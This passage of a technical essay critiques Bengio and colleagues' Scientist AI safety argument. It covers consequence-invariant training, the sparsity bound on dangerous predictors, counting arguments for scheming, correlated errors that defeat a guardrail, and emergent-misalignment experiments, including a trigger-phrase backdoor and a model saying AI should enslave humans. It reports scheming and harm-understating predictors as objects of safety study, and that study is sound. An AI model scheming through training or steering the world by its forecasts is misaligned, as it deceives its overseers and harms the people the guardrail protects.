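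The predictor can still learn about consequences. Training includes questions about what would follow if the system published a given number, as in the election example, and the loss depends only on how far the answer is from the posterior's. If a bank run follows a published forecast, the bank run can enter the dataset for a later training run as an ordinary record. One predictor's answers can therefore affect what a later predictor learns, although nothing rewards the first predictor for this.

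Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to build such an objective. The network learns its beliefs about the past from the dataset, then learns forecasts that follow from those beliefs. The software prevents training on the forecasts from changing the beliefs. Bengio and colleagues have not yet checked that this satisfies the formal version of the requirement.

The formal version is a symmetry. Let $\sigma$ be a reshuffling of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability, such as swapping heads and tails on all future tosses of fair coins. Write $\sigma Q$ for the predictor that answers each question as $Q$ would answer its reshuffled version. Write $T(Q\to Q')$ for the probability that one training step turns $Q$ into $Q'$. The objective $J$ and the training process must then satisfy

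$$J(\sigma Q)=J(Q),\qquad T(\sigma Q\to\sigma Q')=T(Q\to Q').$$

The second equation means that each training step treats a predictor and its reshuffled version alike. Bengio and colleagues place this requirement on training because they cannot place it on the predictor itself. A randomly initialized network almost certainly has lopsided errors that break the symmetry, and a network that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies it perfectly despite being useless.

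They argue that rewarding outcomes violates this requirement. Suppose $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are equally accurate, but the objective gives $Q_1$ a lower loss because using it makes some future coin land heads. With heads and tails swapped, the same objective would have to prefer $\sigma Q_2$, so $J(\sigma Q_1)>J(\sigma Q_2)$. But the symmetry requires the swap to leave each loss unchanged, so $J(Q_1)>J(Q_2)$, a contradiction. They call this a claim with an argument, and leave the exact relation between the informal and formal requirements to future work.

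An objective can satisfy the symmetry if training includes each question as often as its reshuffled versions. It is harder to make the update rule satisfy it, because a network processes questions as words, and the reshuffled version of a short question may be long and odd. Gradient descent could therefore learn one faster than the other. Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and say it is difficult to test from a predictor's answers.

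### The random walk

They illustrate the symmetry with a marker that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor announces a probability that the marker will go right. The actual probability equals the announced one, limited to the range from 1/4 to 3/4. Every announcement in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could use its choice of announcement to steer the marker. To bring the marker to +5, for example, it would announce 3/4 whenever the marker is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

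Left and right are mirror images here, as long as the prior treats all announcements as equally likely. Consequence-invariance then requires the predictor's bias, its announced probability minus 1/2, to satisfy

$$b(-z)=-b(z)$$

at every position $z$. The steering rule fails this test. At both +3 and −3 it announces 3/4, so the bias is +1/4 in both places, whereas the symmetry demands opposite signs. No consequence-invariant predictor can pull the marker toward +5 from everywhere.

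One stated limit is that the symmetry doesn't prevent steering toward a target that the mirror leaves in place. A rule that always pulls the marker back to 0 satisfies the equation, because its biases on the two sides are opposite. This limit is more worrying when the harm is the marker getting 100 steps from 0 in either direction. A predictor can give a step to the right probability 3/4 when the marker is right of 0 and 1/4 when it is left of 0. This also satisfies the equation, and the marker reaches ±100 in about 200 steps on average, compared with 10,000 for a fair walk.

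The other limit is that the strength of the protection depends on the number of equivalent futures. Suppose that untrained networks share the symmetry, that reshuffling turns the harm into $N$ different events, itself included, and that no predictor is dangerous for two of them at once. Invariant training is then equally likely to produce a predictor dangerous for each event, and because these $N$ equal probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, each is at most $1/N$. A bound of one in a million would therefore require a million such events, all describable in the language that the predictor accepts. If the harm is a pandemic, the other events would have to be exactly as probable as the pandemic given any past. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many equivalents a realistic harm would have.

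Their second example puts the marker on a circle of $K$ positions and adds a random offset after deployment. All positions are then equivalent, so an invariant predictor cannot drive the marker to any particular one.

### What can still raise the dangerous share

Consequence-invariance removes the reward for steering the world. But training is still more likely to produce some predictors than others with the same loss, because gradient descent reaches some arrangements of weights far more easily than others. If an easily learned rule happens to understate one hazard, training can produce it often without any signal about harm. Bengio and colleagues call this accidental enrichment. They think a large amount of enrichment is unlikely, because the features that guide training would have to contain information about where to find a small, coordinated set of dangerous predictors.

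The same expectation about coordination underlies their case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$. In the mental-health example, the guardrail has to pass 10,000 risky turns. Let $p_1$ be the share of predictors in a loss band that make any one of these errors in the dangerous direction, and set it at 1 percent. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that make all of them would be

$$p_1^{10{,}000}=(10^{-2})^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}.$$

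Bengio and colleagues warn that $p_1$ is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence, because $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the actual share of predictors with the whole pattern. If one predictor in a million has a single misreading that covers every risky turn, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least one in a million, and the figure with 20,000 zeros is irrelevant.

### The bound for a single band

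Appendix B of the paper replaces independence with geometry. Think of a predictor's errors as an arrow pointing away from the posterior, in a space with roughly one dimension per question. The length of the arrow corresponds to the loss, so predictors in one band have arrows of about equal length that point in different directions. Danger requires an unusual direction, with a large part of the error falling on the few questions that matter for the harm. For each band, the result is

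$$\nu_t(\mathcal A\mid B)\le\exp\big[K_B(t)+K_B^{\mu}+\ln N_H(B)-d_B\Psi_B\big].$$

Bengio and colleagues assume that, if errors were spread neutrally over the band, the chance of matching one particular harmful pattern would be at most $e^{-d_B\Psi_B}$, where $d_B$ is the effective number of dimensions in the band and $\Psi_B$ is a rate per dimension. The other terms make such a match less rare.

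$N_H(B)$ is the number of harmful patterns. If these patterns cover every dangerous predictor, the chance of matching at least one is at most $N_H(B)$ times the chance of matching a given one.

$K_B^{\mu}$ corrects for the fact that random starting weights do not spread errors neutrally. The appendix suggests that starting a network with outputs near one half helps if a dangerous false "safe" requires a harm estimate near zero. But the guardrail in the main text compares the estimated chance of harm with and without the answer, so if the network outputs one half in both cases, the guardrail detects no increase and allows the answer.

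$K_B(t)$ covers training, and is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any feature visible to the optimiser, such as the size of the gradients or the curvature of the loss, can raise the probability that a predictor is dangerous. If training selects among the predictors in a band only by these features, it cannot raise the dangerous share by more than a factor of $e^{K_B(t)}$. When some feature identifies dangerous predictors perfectly, this factor is 1 divided by their original share, and the bound is again useless. Bengio and colleagues expect $K_B(t)$ and $\ln N_H(B)$ to be roughly proportional to $m_H$, the number of independent errors that the harm requires, and therefore tiny compared with $d_B$. They give reasons for this but no proof.

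### The special case with a Beta distribution

The appendix works out $\Psi_B$ for the case in which every direction is equally likely. Picking a random direction in $d$ dimensions is equivalent to drawing $d$ independent normal random numbers and rescaling the resulting arrow to length 1. Let $X$ be the sum of the squares of the $m$ harm-relevant numbers and $Y$ the sum for the rest. The harm-relevant share of the squared error is then

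$$v_H=\frac{X}{X+Y}\sim\text{Beta}\Big(\frac m2,\frac{d-m}{2}\Big),$$

where the Beta distribution is a standard family for random shares between 0 and 1. The average share is $p=m/d$. Danger requires $v_H$ to reach some higher threshold $v$.

To limit the chance of this, note that the share reaches $v$ exactly when $(1-v)X-vY\ge0$. For any suitable $s>0$, the probability is at most the average of $e^{s((1-v)X-vY)}$, which for sums of squared normal numbers equals

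$$\big(1-2s(1-v)\big)^{-m/2}\,\big(1+2sv\big)^{-(d-m)/2}.$$

Choosing $s$ so that the left bracket equals $p/v$ makes the right bracket $(1-p)/(1-v)$, and the product becomes

$$\Pr(v_H\ge v)\le\exp\Big[-\frac d2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,v)\Big].$$

The paper's formula mistakenly reverses the two arguments of the divergence, giving $\mathrm{KL}(v\,\|\,p)$. *Perturbed Kullback-Leibler Deviation Bounds for Dirichlet Processes* (2025) lists the standard bound for a Beta distribution with the average first, as in the derivation above. The printed order is correct for the corresponding bound on the share of heads in a series of coin flips, which *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (2018) covers.

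With 1,000,000 dimensions, 100 harm-relevant ones and a threshold share of 0.01, the average share is 0.0001. The printed formula gives an exponent of $0.0362\times500{,}000$, or about 18,100, and so a bound of $e^{-18{,}100}$. With its arguments in the correct order, the formula gives $0.00949\times500{,}000$, or about 4,744. The exact probability is about $e^{-4{,}752}$, so the printed "upper bound" is far too low. Both the printed bound and the exact probability are tiny, and the mistake does not affect Theorem 5.26, but at lower thresholds the exponents are small enough for the other terms to matter.

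| Threshold share | Multiple of the average share | Correct bound | Bound as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 2 | $e^{-15}$ | $e^{-19}$ |
| 0.001 | 10 | $e^{-335}$ | $e^{-701}$ |
| 0.01 | 100 | $e^{-4{,}744}$ | $e^{-18{,}100}$ |

Suppose any 100 of the million questions could be the harmful set. There are about $e^{1{,}018}$ such sets, so $\ln N_H$ is 1,018. At a threshold of 0.01, this leaves an exponent of about 3,726, which only an enormous training term $K_B(t)$ could cancel. At 0.001, the number of sets outweighs the rarity even without the training term, and the bound rises above 1.

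For small shares the correct exponent is approximately

$$\frac{m}{2}\,(r-1-\ln r),$$

where $r$ is the threshold divided by the average share. The number of dimensions matters only through $r$. A million dimensions help a great deal if a dangerous predictor must put a fixed share of its error on the harmful questions, but not at all if the required share shrinks in proportion as dimensions are added.

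The threshold also depends on the band. The false "safe" answers considered earlier each add about 1.6 nats of loss, so 100 of them add 160. If the average loss gap is 0.01 over a million equally weighted questions, the total is 10,000 nats, and the harmful errors make up 1.6 percent of it. At a gap of 0.1, they make up only 0.16 percent. If we treat loss as proportional to squared error, which is rough for errors this large, the exponent falls from about 7,760 to about 612. Harmful errors are therefore harder to rule out in bands with larger loss gaps, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ has to cover the worst band.

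The score in this special case doesn't depend on the direction of each error, so it also counts predictors that overestimate the harm on the same questions. Requiring all 100 errors to be underestimates would multiply the probability by $2^{-100}$, or about $e^{-69}$. In this model, almost all the rarity comes from concentrating the error on a few questions. Little comes from the errors agreeing in direction, which the chatbot illustration emphasises.

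The bound depends on errors spreading evenly over the million directions. Bengio and colleagues warn that the exponent can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes, because many predictors then have such errors. A smaller effective dimension would also weaken the bound. If a network's errors varied in only 10,000 independent directions, including the 100 harmful ones, the average harmful share would be 0.01, and about half of all predictors in the band would reach the threshold. A network computes every answer from the same weights, so its errors on different questions are unlikely to be independent.

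## Are dangerous predictors rare among networks that predict well?

Almost every network with random weights outputs noise, so it has no hidden plan, but it can't predict anything either. But the sparsity $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any loss band, including the low-loss bands, which contain the very few random networks that predict well. To answer questions about poisons, lies and bank runs, such a network needs internal structure that tracks them, and a dangerous predictor could use the same structure.

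Rarity among all random networks is therefore a poor guide to $R_{\text{shell}}$, and Bengio's informal claim about predictors with goals concerns that kind of rarity. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the safety argument needs the stronger claim that dangerous predictors stay rare at any fixed level of loss.

Some researchers argue that dangerous predictors are rare among networks that predict well, because a predictor can be wrong in a vast number of ways and few of those errors would help cause a particular harm. Others have used *counting arguments* like this one to conclude that most capable systems would be dangerous.

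### The counting argument for scheming

A *schemer* is a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a talk by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, uses the example of a model trained to collect gold coins. One model might collect them because it has the goal its trainers intended. Another might have the goal of collecting gold coins over all future time. If it understands how training works, it will do whatever training rewards now and pursue that goal once nobody can correct it. The goal could just as well be stamps or paperclips, since each would lead to the same good behaviour in training. These models all perform equally well, so which one training produces depends on the inductive bias of training. Hubinger argued that deception is the default outcome.

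Joe Carlsmith examined the argument at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). In its strict form, it runs:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training.
2. A schemer can score well with almost any long-term goal.
3. So more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the last step. If Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we still can't tell where Bob ate, because he may prefer Mexican food. Gradient descent may likewise favour one class of model regardless of how many members it has. Carlsmith also shows how quickly training could overcome a bad ratio. If there are $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every other goal, and each training step can at least halve the set of candidates, then 100 extra steps would cancel the ratio, and a large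 training run may have more than a million steps. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, which relies only on there seeming to be many ways to end up with a schemer, and concludes that we should take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it.

A scheming Scientist AI predictor would match the posterior on ordinary questions but understate a harm when doing so served its goal. Consequence-invariant training makes such a goal less likely to develop, and some people who find the counting argument persuasive for other systems think scheming is unlikely in a model trained only to predict. But the strict version of that argument requires only that schemers score as well as other models, and schemers in the near-optimal set can. If the strict argument were sound, most networks in the low-loss bands would be schemers and $R_{\text{shell}}$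 would be close to 1. Bengio and colleagues also use a counting argument, but they conclude that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is close to 0.

### What the count leaves out

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) tried the same reasoning on a question with a known answer, whether a network that fits its training data will also do well on new data. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ different functions fit all 992 training problems. A function picked at random from these would have about a 1 in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ chance of getting more than half of all problems right. Counting functions this way would lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but real networks do generalise, and wider ones usually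 do so better.

Some networks fit their training data but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded a classifier for failing on held-out examples. The resulting networks had near-perfect training accuracy but scored below 53 percent on new examples, where guessing gives 50 and ordinary training reached 98.5. The bad networks were often close in weight space to the normally trained one, but gradient descent found them only when the loss included the added term.

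Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should treat outcomes as equally likely when we know no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, dividing a die roll by face gives each face a probability of one sixth, but treating every orientation in space as equally likely implies that the die should often come to rest on a corner. We can't draw any conclusion from a count without a *measure*, which is a rule for how much weight each possibility gets, and a reason to think that training roughly follows it.

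One answer to Belrose and Pope is that they should have counted weight settings instead of functions, because training chooses weights and many settings can compute the same function. If a network stores a million bits and memorising the training data uses 500,000 of them, the other 500,000 can take any value, which gives $2^{500{,}000}$ memorising networks. If a general rule for addition uses only 1,000 bits, $2^{999{,}000}$ networks follow the rule. Counted this way, networks that generalise vastly outnumber the memorisers, as experience suggests. This defends counting as a method, but it makes a count of possible goals insufficient. Someone would have to estimate how many weight settings produce schemers, and nobody has done that. Carlsmith similarly conceded in a footnote that a set of possible goals needs a measure, although a real computer has finitely many weight settings to count.

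Belrose and Pope also reject the hazy version, because the same reasoning would have made failure to generalise a serious worry too. This seems right, but it removes an argument for scheming without giving one against it. They add that deep learning is strongly biased toward generalising as people want, since it would otherwise have no economic value. That is good evidence about common questions but weaker evidence about the rare questions on which a guardrail depends, as the copies of BERT showed.

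### Does the same reply undercut the sparsity claim?

The theorem itself isn't affected, because its measure is the distribution of untrained networks, which makes the dangerous share in a loss band a definite number. The enrichment factor $C_{\text{bad}}$ covers any difference between that distribution and the one training produces. Bengio and colleagues define danger by the harm that a guarded predictor adds, so they don't have to settle what counts as a goal. Belrose and Pope dispute even that, since they regard talk of an AI's goals as a summary of its behaviour.

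The difficulty is that the reasons for expecting $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small rely on a different measure. The mental-health example multiplies 10,000 separate error rates, and the appendix starts from errors spread neutrally over a loss band. This is close to counting functions, the method that failed badly for addition. The appendix's corrections for initialization and training have to account for the difference between the measures, and Bengio and colleagues expect these corrections to be tiny compared with the number of questions.

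In the addition example, the corrections would have to be enormous. If even a modest share of trained networks get more than half the problems right, then initialization and training have together raised that share by a factor of about $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$. The natural logarithm of that factor is about 426 million, or about 4 for each of the 100 million questions. So the logarithm grew with the number of questions, even though the rule for addition fits in a few lines.

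The addition example doesn't estimate the corrections for a Scientist AI. It considers all functions that fit 992 problems, whereas a loss band fixes the average error over all the training questions, and its correction favoured good behaviour. But it shows that a neutral count can be wrong by a factor comparable to the rarity it predicts. Real networks favour patterns over scattered answers, even in their errors. Scattered errors make up almost all of the neutral count, so the figure with 20,000 zeros in the mental-health example mostly reflects how rarely scattered errors would line up by chance. It would be more useful to estimate how often the patterned errors of a competent network line up with a harm.

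Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares counting arguments about AI with the creationist argument that working proteins could not have arisen by chance because only a tiny fraction of possible proteins work. The comparison fits the sparsity claim to some extent, because rarity among all possibilities is weak evidence about what a selective process will produce. But natural selection rewarded proteins that worked, while consequence-invariant training is supposed to give no reward for danger. Bengio and colleagues can therefore reasonably say that a rare outcome should stay rare if nothing selects for it. Their argument still requires dangerous predictors to be rare among the networks that training chooses from.

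### One feature, thousands of errors

A network learns internal *features*, such as a detector for calm wording, and uses each one in many answers rather than learning each answer separately. A single mistaken link between calm wording and safety could therefore produce most of the 10,000 errors in the mental-health example.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Give each predictor a score on each of the 10,000 risky turns, drawn from a normal distribution, and suppose it makes the dangerous error when its score is in the top 1 percent. Part of the score is shared across all turns and the rest is separate for each turn. If $\rho$ is the share of the variance that comes from the shared part, then with this many turns the probability of errors on at least half of them is very nearly

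$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $\rho$ is zero, the errors are independent and the usual calculation for coin flips applies.

| Share of variance from the shared part | Predictors wrong on at least half the turns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in $10^{7{,}000}$ |
| 10% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 20% | 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

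The error rate on any one turn is 1 percent in every row. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for a guardrail, so these numbers are only illustrations. The rarity depends almost entirely on an assumption about independence, and a moderate amount of sharing raises the probability by thousands of orders of magnitude.

Sharing a feature also makes errors more likely to go in the same direction. If 10,000 errors were independent and equally likely to overstate or understate the harm, the chance that all of them understated it would be $2^{-10{,}000}$. If they all come from one feature and so share its direction, the chance is one half.

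The appendix's own model, which treats a predictor's errors as a random direction in a high-dimensional space, gives a similar result when the number of dimensions is small. Suppose errors vary in only 200 independent directions, 2 of them relevant to the harm, and a predictor is dangerous if those 2 account for at least a tenth of its squared error. With 2 relevant directions, the probability has a simple exact form:

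$$(1-0.1)^{(200-2)/2}=0.9^{99}\approx 0.00003,$$

or about 3 in 100,000. The formula printed in the appendix gives about 5 in 10 million. That can't be an upper bound, since it is smaller than the exact value, and the cause is the reversed divergence found in the earlier Beta calculation. The corrected formula gives a bound of about 8 in 10,000.

In the next table, only the number of directions changes. The relevant share of them stays at 1 percent and the threshold at a tenth.

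| Independent directions | Harm-relevant | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | $e^{-35{,}700}$ |
| 10,000 | 100 | $e^{-357}$ |
| 200 | 2 | $e^{-7.1}$ |

The 200 is again illustrative, not measured. A chance of 3 in 100,000 might be acceptable for some harms, but the other terms in the bound can easily raise it much higher. If any pair of the 200 directions could be the harmful one, multiplying by the 19,900 possible pairs gives a bound of about 60 percent. If only one pair is harmful but training raises the dangerous share a hundredfold, the bound is 0.3 percent.

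The guardrail's design makes one shared error especially worrying. If a competent predictor always gave the same estimate of harm whether or not the system released an answer, the guardrail would release every answer, for every kind of harm. The predictor would be dangerous if enough of those answers were useful for causing harm.

The error would raise the average loss very little, because releasing a single answer usually changes nothing and the predictor would usually be right. Suppose a tenth of training questions concern safety, the release matters in one in 1,000 of those, and the typical penalty is 0.006 nats, as in the earlier catastrophe example. The average loss would rise by 0.0000006 nats. A network could also plausibly learn the world's general regularities before it learns what its own answers do. If so, a large share of the predictors in some loss band could have this flaw,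 and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is set by the worst band.

Some harms probably do require several unrelated errors. Bengio and colleagues say that the predictor would have to misjudge harm across a wider range of questions for a system to help one actor accumulate resources without deceiving its evaluators. If that took five unrelated misreadings, each present in one predictor in 1,000, only one in $10^{15}$ would have all five. So the sparsity argument is more convincing for harms that no single misconception could enable. To use it, a designer would have to show for each harm that no such misconception exists, but ignoring the effect of its own answers might be enough for a predictor to enable almost any of them.

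### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on chat models show that a small change can affect behaviour across many subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, further training on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect also appeared in other models but was often weaker, at about 5 percent for an open model from Alibaba.

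In two control experiments, models did not become misaligned when trained on secure code for the same kind of request, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching a security class. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and it apparently mattered that the examples showed an assistant secretly harming a user. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. It became misaligned only when the phrase appeared, so a test without the phrase would have missed the problem.

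In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time while remaining coherent in 99 percent of answers, and the effect appeared in models with only half a billion weights. A tiny add-on that changed the network's internal activity along a single direction was enough to produce it. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the same group extracted a direction from one misaligned model and found that removing it also greatly reduced misalignment in models trained on other data.

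Here one internal direction influences answers on many unrelated subjects, which is the kind of sharing the objection is about. That makes a model with thousands of independent errors look unrealistic, at least for errors that training introduces together.

There are good reasons why the effect may not carry over to a Scientist AI predictor. Chat models learn many characters from human text, and further training makes one of them, the assistant, the default. The insecure code plausibly produced the results by making a malicious character more likely. A predictor that never learned to please users or imitate an assistant has no default character to replace. Its dataset would present insecure code as something someone wrote, and the predictor would try to explain that fact rather than copy the code.

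The loss also differs. In these experiments, the further training used only the narrow examples, so the loss did not penalize changes in the model's other answers. The predictor's loss covers all subjects throughout training, so a shift affecting a fifth of its answers about people and AI would increase it substantially.

Neither reason rules out the underlying mechanism. A predictor has to represent malicious people to forecast what they will do, so it needs features for malice and deceit even if it has no character of its own. The error about calm wording doesn't involve a character. A modest shift confined to questions that are rare in training would also avoid most of the penalty for a broad one. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect a predictor to become malicious, but they do give a reason to expect its errors to be correlated.

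### What the training objective can detect

The simpler of Bengio and colleagues' two replies to the worry about shared errors is that such errors raise the loss. A fault that affects many answers moves the predictor into a higher loss band. Within a band, only small or localised faults remain, and few of those support a harmful plan.

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the maximum over all bands, so a predictor still counts towards it after moving into a worse band. The reply works better with the version of the bound in the appendix, which weights each band by the share of trained predictors in it. Suppose one predictor in 100 is dangerous in a high-loss band and one in a billion in a low-loss band, and training leaves only one run in a million in the high-loss band. Ignoring enrichment, the chance of a dangerous predictor is about 1 in 100 million, although $R_{\text{shell}}$ is 1 in 100. Deploying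 only predictors with very low loss therefore helps protect against broad faults, but not against faults that add almost no loss, such as ignoring the effect of a release.

Their other reply is that the objective checks answers against one another, so an error in one place has to fit with the predictor's answers about paraphrases, implications and contradictions. Suppose half of all risky conversations are calm, and the true chance of harm is 50 percent in both calm and other conversations. A predictor that puts it at 1 percent for calm conversations and 50 percent for the others must, to be consistent, put the overall chance at 25.5 percent. If the dataset contains reliable overall figures, they will contradict this. Consistency thus spreads a narrow error to questions where the data can expose it. No such figures exist for a hazard that has never occurred or that nobody has recorded, so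 the predictor can be consistently wrong about it.

The Explainer is meant to strengthen this check. The predictor assigns a probability to each statement in the explanation, and those probabilities determine the final answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that a false "safe" can't be plausible at each step and still reach a harmful conclusion without some penalty. This is a good argument against a network that has the right answer somewhere and conceals it, because its false explanation would have to be consistent with all its other outputs. The argument is much weaker against a misconception. If the Explainer proposes that the message is calm and that calm messages rarely come before harm, the same network evaluates both statements, and it may give the second a high probability without concealing anything.

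Bengio and colleagues accept that an inner optimiser could in principle produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They respond that it would have to either reveal itself in its explanations or keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which they describe as high-loss behaviour. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that localised errors remain possible within a loss band.

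## Which solutions does gradient descent tend to find?

Localised errors remain possible within a loss band, so the bound also depends on enrichment, which $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits. Nobody has measured enrichment for dangerous predictors, but theorists have spent about a decade comparing trained networks with other networks that fit the same data, mostly to explain why trained ones do well on new examples. Some of that work gives exact results, but only for very small models. The rest consists of measurements on networks that are tiny by current standards.

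### What theorists have proved for simple models

A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has two weights and one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and correct output 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit. Gradient descent on the squared error can only move the weights along the direction (1, 2), because the gradient is always a multiple of the inputs. If it starts from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 2). If it starts from (4, −2), it ends at (5, 0). Both solutions output 5 on the training example, but for the new inputs 1 and 0, the first gives 1 and the second gives 5. Starting from zero always leads to the solution with the smallest *norm* (here, the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

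For yes/no questions scored with log loss, the solution gradient descent finds can be independent of its starting point. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies linear models on data that some setting of the weights classifies perfectly. Doubling such weights makes every answer more confident and lowers the loss, so the weights grow forever, but only their direction affects the classification. The paper proves that, from any starting point and with a small enough step size, this direction converges to the *maximum-margin* solution, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. An example with score $u$ on the correct side contributes to the gradient in proportion to about $e^{-u}$. An example with a score of 5 therefore counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of 10, and eventually only the nearest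 examples determine the boundary.

Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is extremely slow. After $t$ steps, the loss falls as $1/t$, but the distance to that direction falls only as $1/\log t$. Halving the distance left after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps in total, and cutting it to a tenth would take about $10^{30}$. Soudry and colleagues add that the result is specific to gradient descent, and that adaptive variants such as Adam have a different bias.

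In 2020, Lyu and Li extended the result to deep networks whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of c when all the weights are multiplied by c. *Position* (2026) describes their further finding that margins kept growing on two standard image datasets after the networks had fitted all the training data. Standard language models lack the scaling property that the theorem requires. The theorem is also of little use for a predictor trained toward a posterior of 0.75. The log loss for that answer is lowest at a score of about 1.1, so there is no endless growth to determine the direction of the weights. The theorem applies mainly to questions where the posterior is almost exactly 0 or 1.

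After these results, many researchers hoped that some norm would also describe the bias in deeper models. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, showed that this can fail in a very small problem. The task is to fill in the missing entry of

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Any value of $x$ fits the three known entries, and the common matrix norms are smallest at $x=0$. Razin and Cohen wrote the matrix as a product of two or more matrices and trained these factors with an idealised gradient descent that takes tiny steps. With probability at least one half over the random starting weights, $x$ goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the matrix.

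Roughly speaking, the matrix's *rank*, the number of independent patterns it contains, shrinks instead. At $x=0$ the matrix has two patterns of equal strength, 1 and 1. At $x=10$ their strengths are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is nearly a single pattern. Razin and Cohen suggest that low rank describes the bias better than any norm, and they found the same tendency in one class of nonlinear networks. A bias towards few patterns is still a kind of simplicity, but it makes $x$ enormous, which is probably not what someone would expect from a preference for simple solutions.

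### Random weights already favour simple functions

Other researchers think most of the bias is there before training starts. If we draw a network's weights at random, some functions come up far more often than others, and the frequent ones tend to be simple.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this on networks with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are $2^{128}$ (about $3\times10^{38}$) such lists. They drew 100 million random weight settings and measured the complexity $K$ of each resulting list by how far it could be compressed. The probability of a function fell by about half for each extra bit of complexity. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit, so the two effects cancel:

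$$2^{K}\times 2^{-K}=1.$$

Random networks produced each simple list much more often than each complex one, but there are many more complex lists, so simple and complex lists came up about equally often overall.

The fall in probability with complexity $K$ must almost exactly cancel the growth in the number of functions. If the probability fell as $2^{-0.9K}$, functions with 100 bits of complexity would together come up $2^{8}=256$ times as often as functions with 20 bits. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in some of their networks by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function, but after training on 64 of the 128 inputs, these networks did clearly worse on simple targets than the networks with the stronger bias. Gradient descent did not make up for the weaker bias. Both kinds of network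 failed when the target was very complex.

These networks are small enough for researchers to calculate nearly everything. The earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports similar patterns for image classifiers, for which some of the calculations were already infeasible. It also cautions that models such as GPT-4 probably owe much of their success to biases other than simplicity.

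### How closely training matches random sampling

Suppose we trained networks by repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. The share of kept networks that compute a given function would be that function's Bayesian posterior probability, with the distribution of functions computed by untrained networks as the prior. If gradient descent produced functions in the same proportions, it would add no bias of its own, and the enrichment factor would be 1 among networks that fit the data.

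Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, came close to measuring which solutions gradient descent tends to find. They trained a network a million times to tell even from odd digits. Each run used 10,000 images and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. They then recorded the network's answers on 100 new images, for which about $10^{30}$ lists of answers were possible. They also drew a million samples from the Bayesian distribution, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The same few tens of lists made up 90 percent of the outcomes under both methods, and each list's two probabilities typically agreed within a factor of ten. Other architectures and optimisers gave similar agreement.

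For common outcomes, the enrichment factor was below about ten. This supports the bound for those outcomes, but not for the rare ones it is meant to cover. The lists that appeared in both samples covered 97.7 percent of the trained networks. The other 2.3 percent produced lists that never appeared in the million Bayesian draws. Some of this must be chance, since a list that comes up on average once in a million draws will often be missing from a given million. For lists that rare, the experiment can't distinguish an enrichment factor of 1 from one of 1,000. It would also count a network that was wrong about one unusual kind of image as identical to a good one if none of the 100 test images were of that kind.

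The mental-health example assumed independent errors, which made danger look extremely rare. Mingard and colleagues also found that the chance of a network misclassifying several images at once was close to the product of the separate chances, so errors on ordinary digit images were nearly independent. This supports the independence assumption for everyday mistakes, but it doesn't help much with a misconception that covers many questions.

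#### Guess and check

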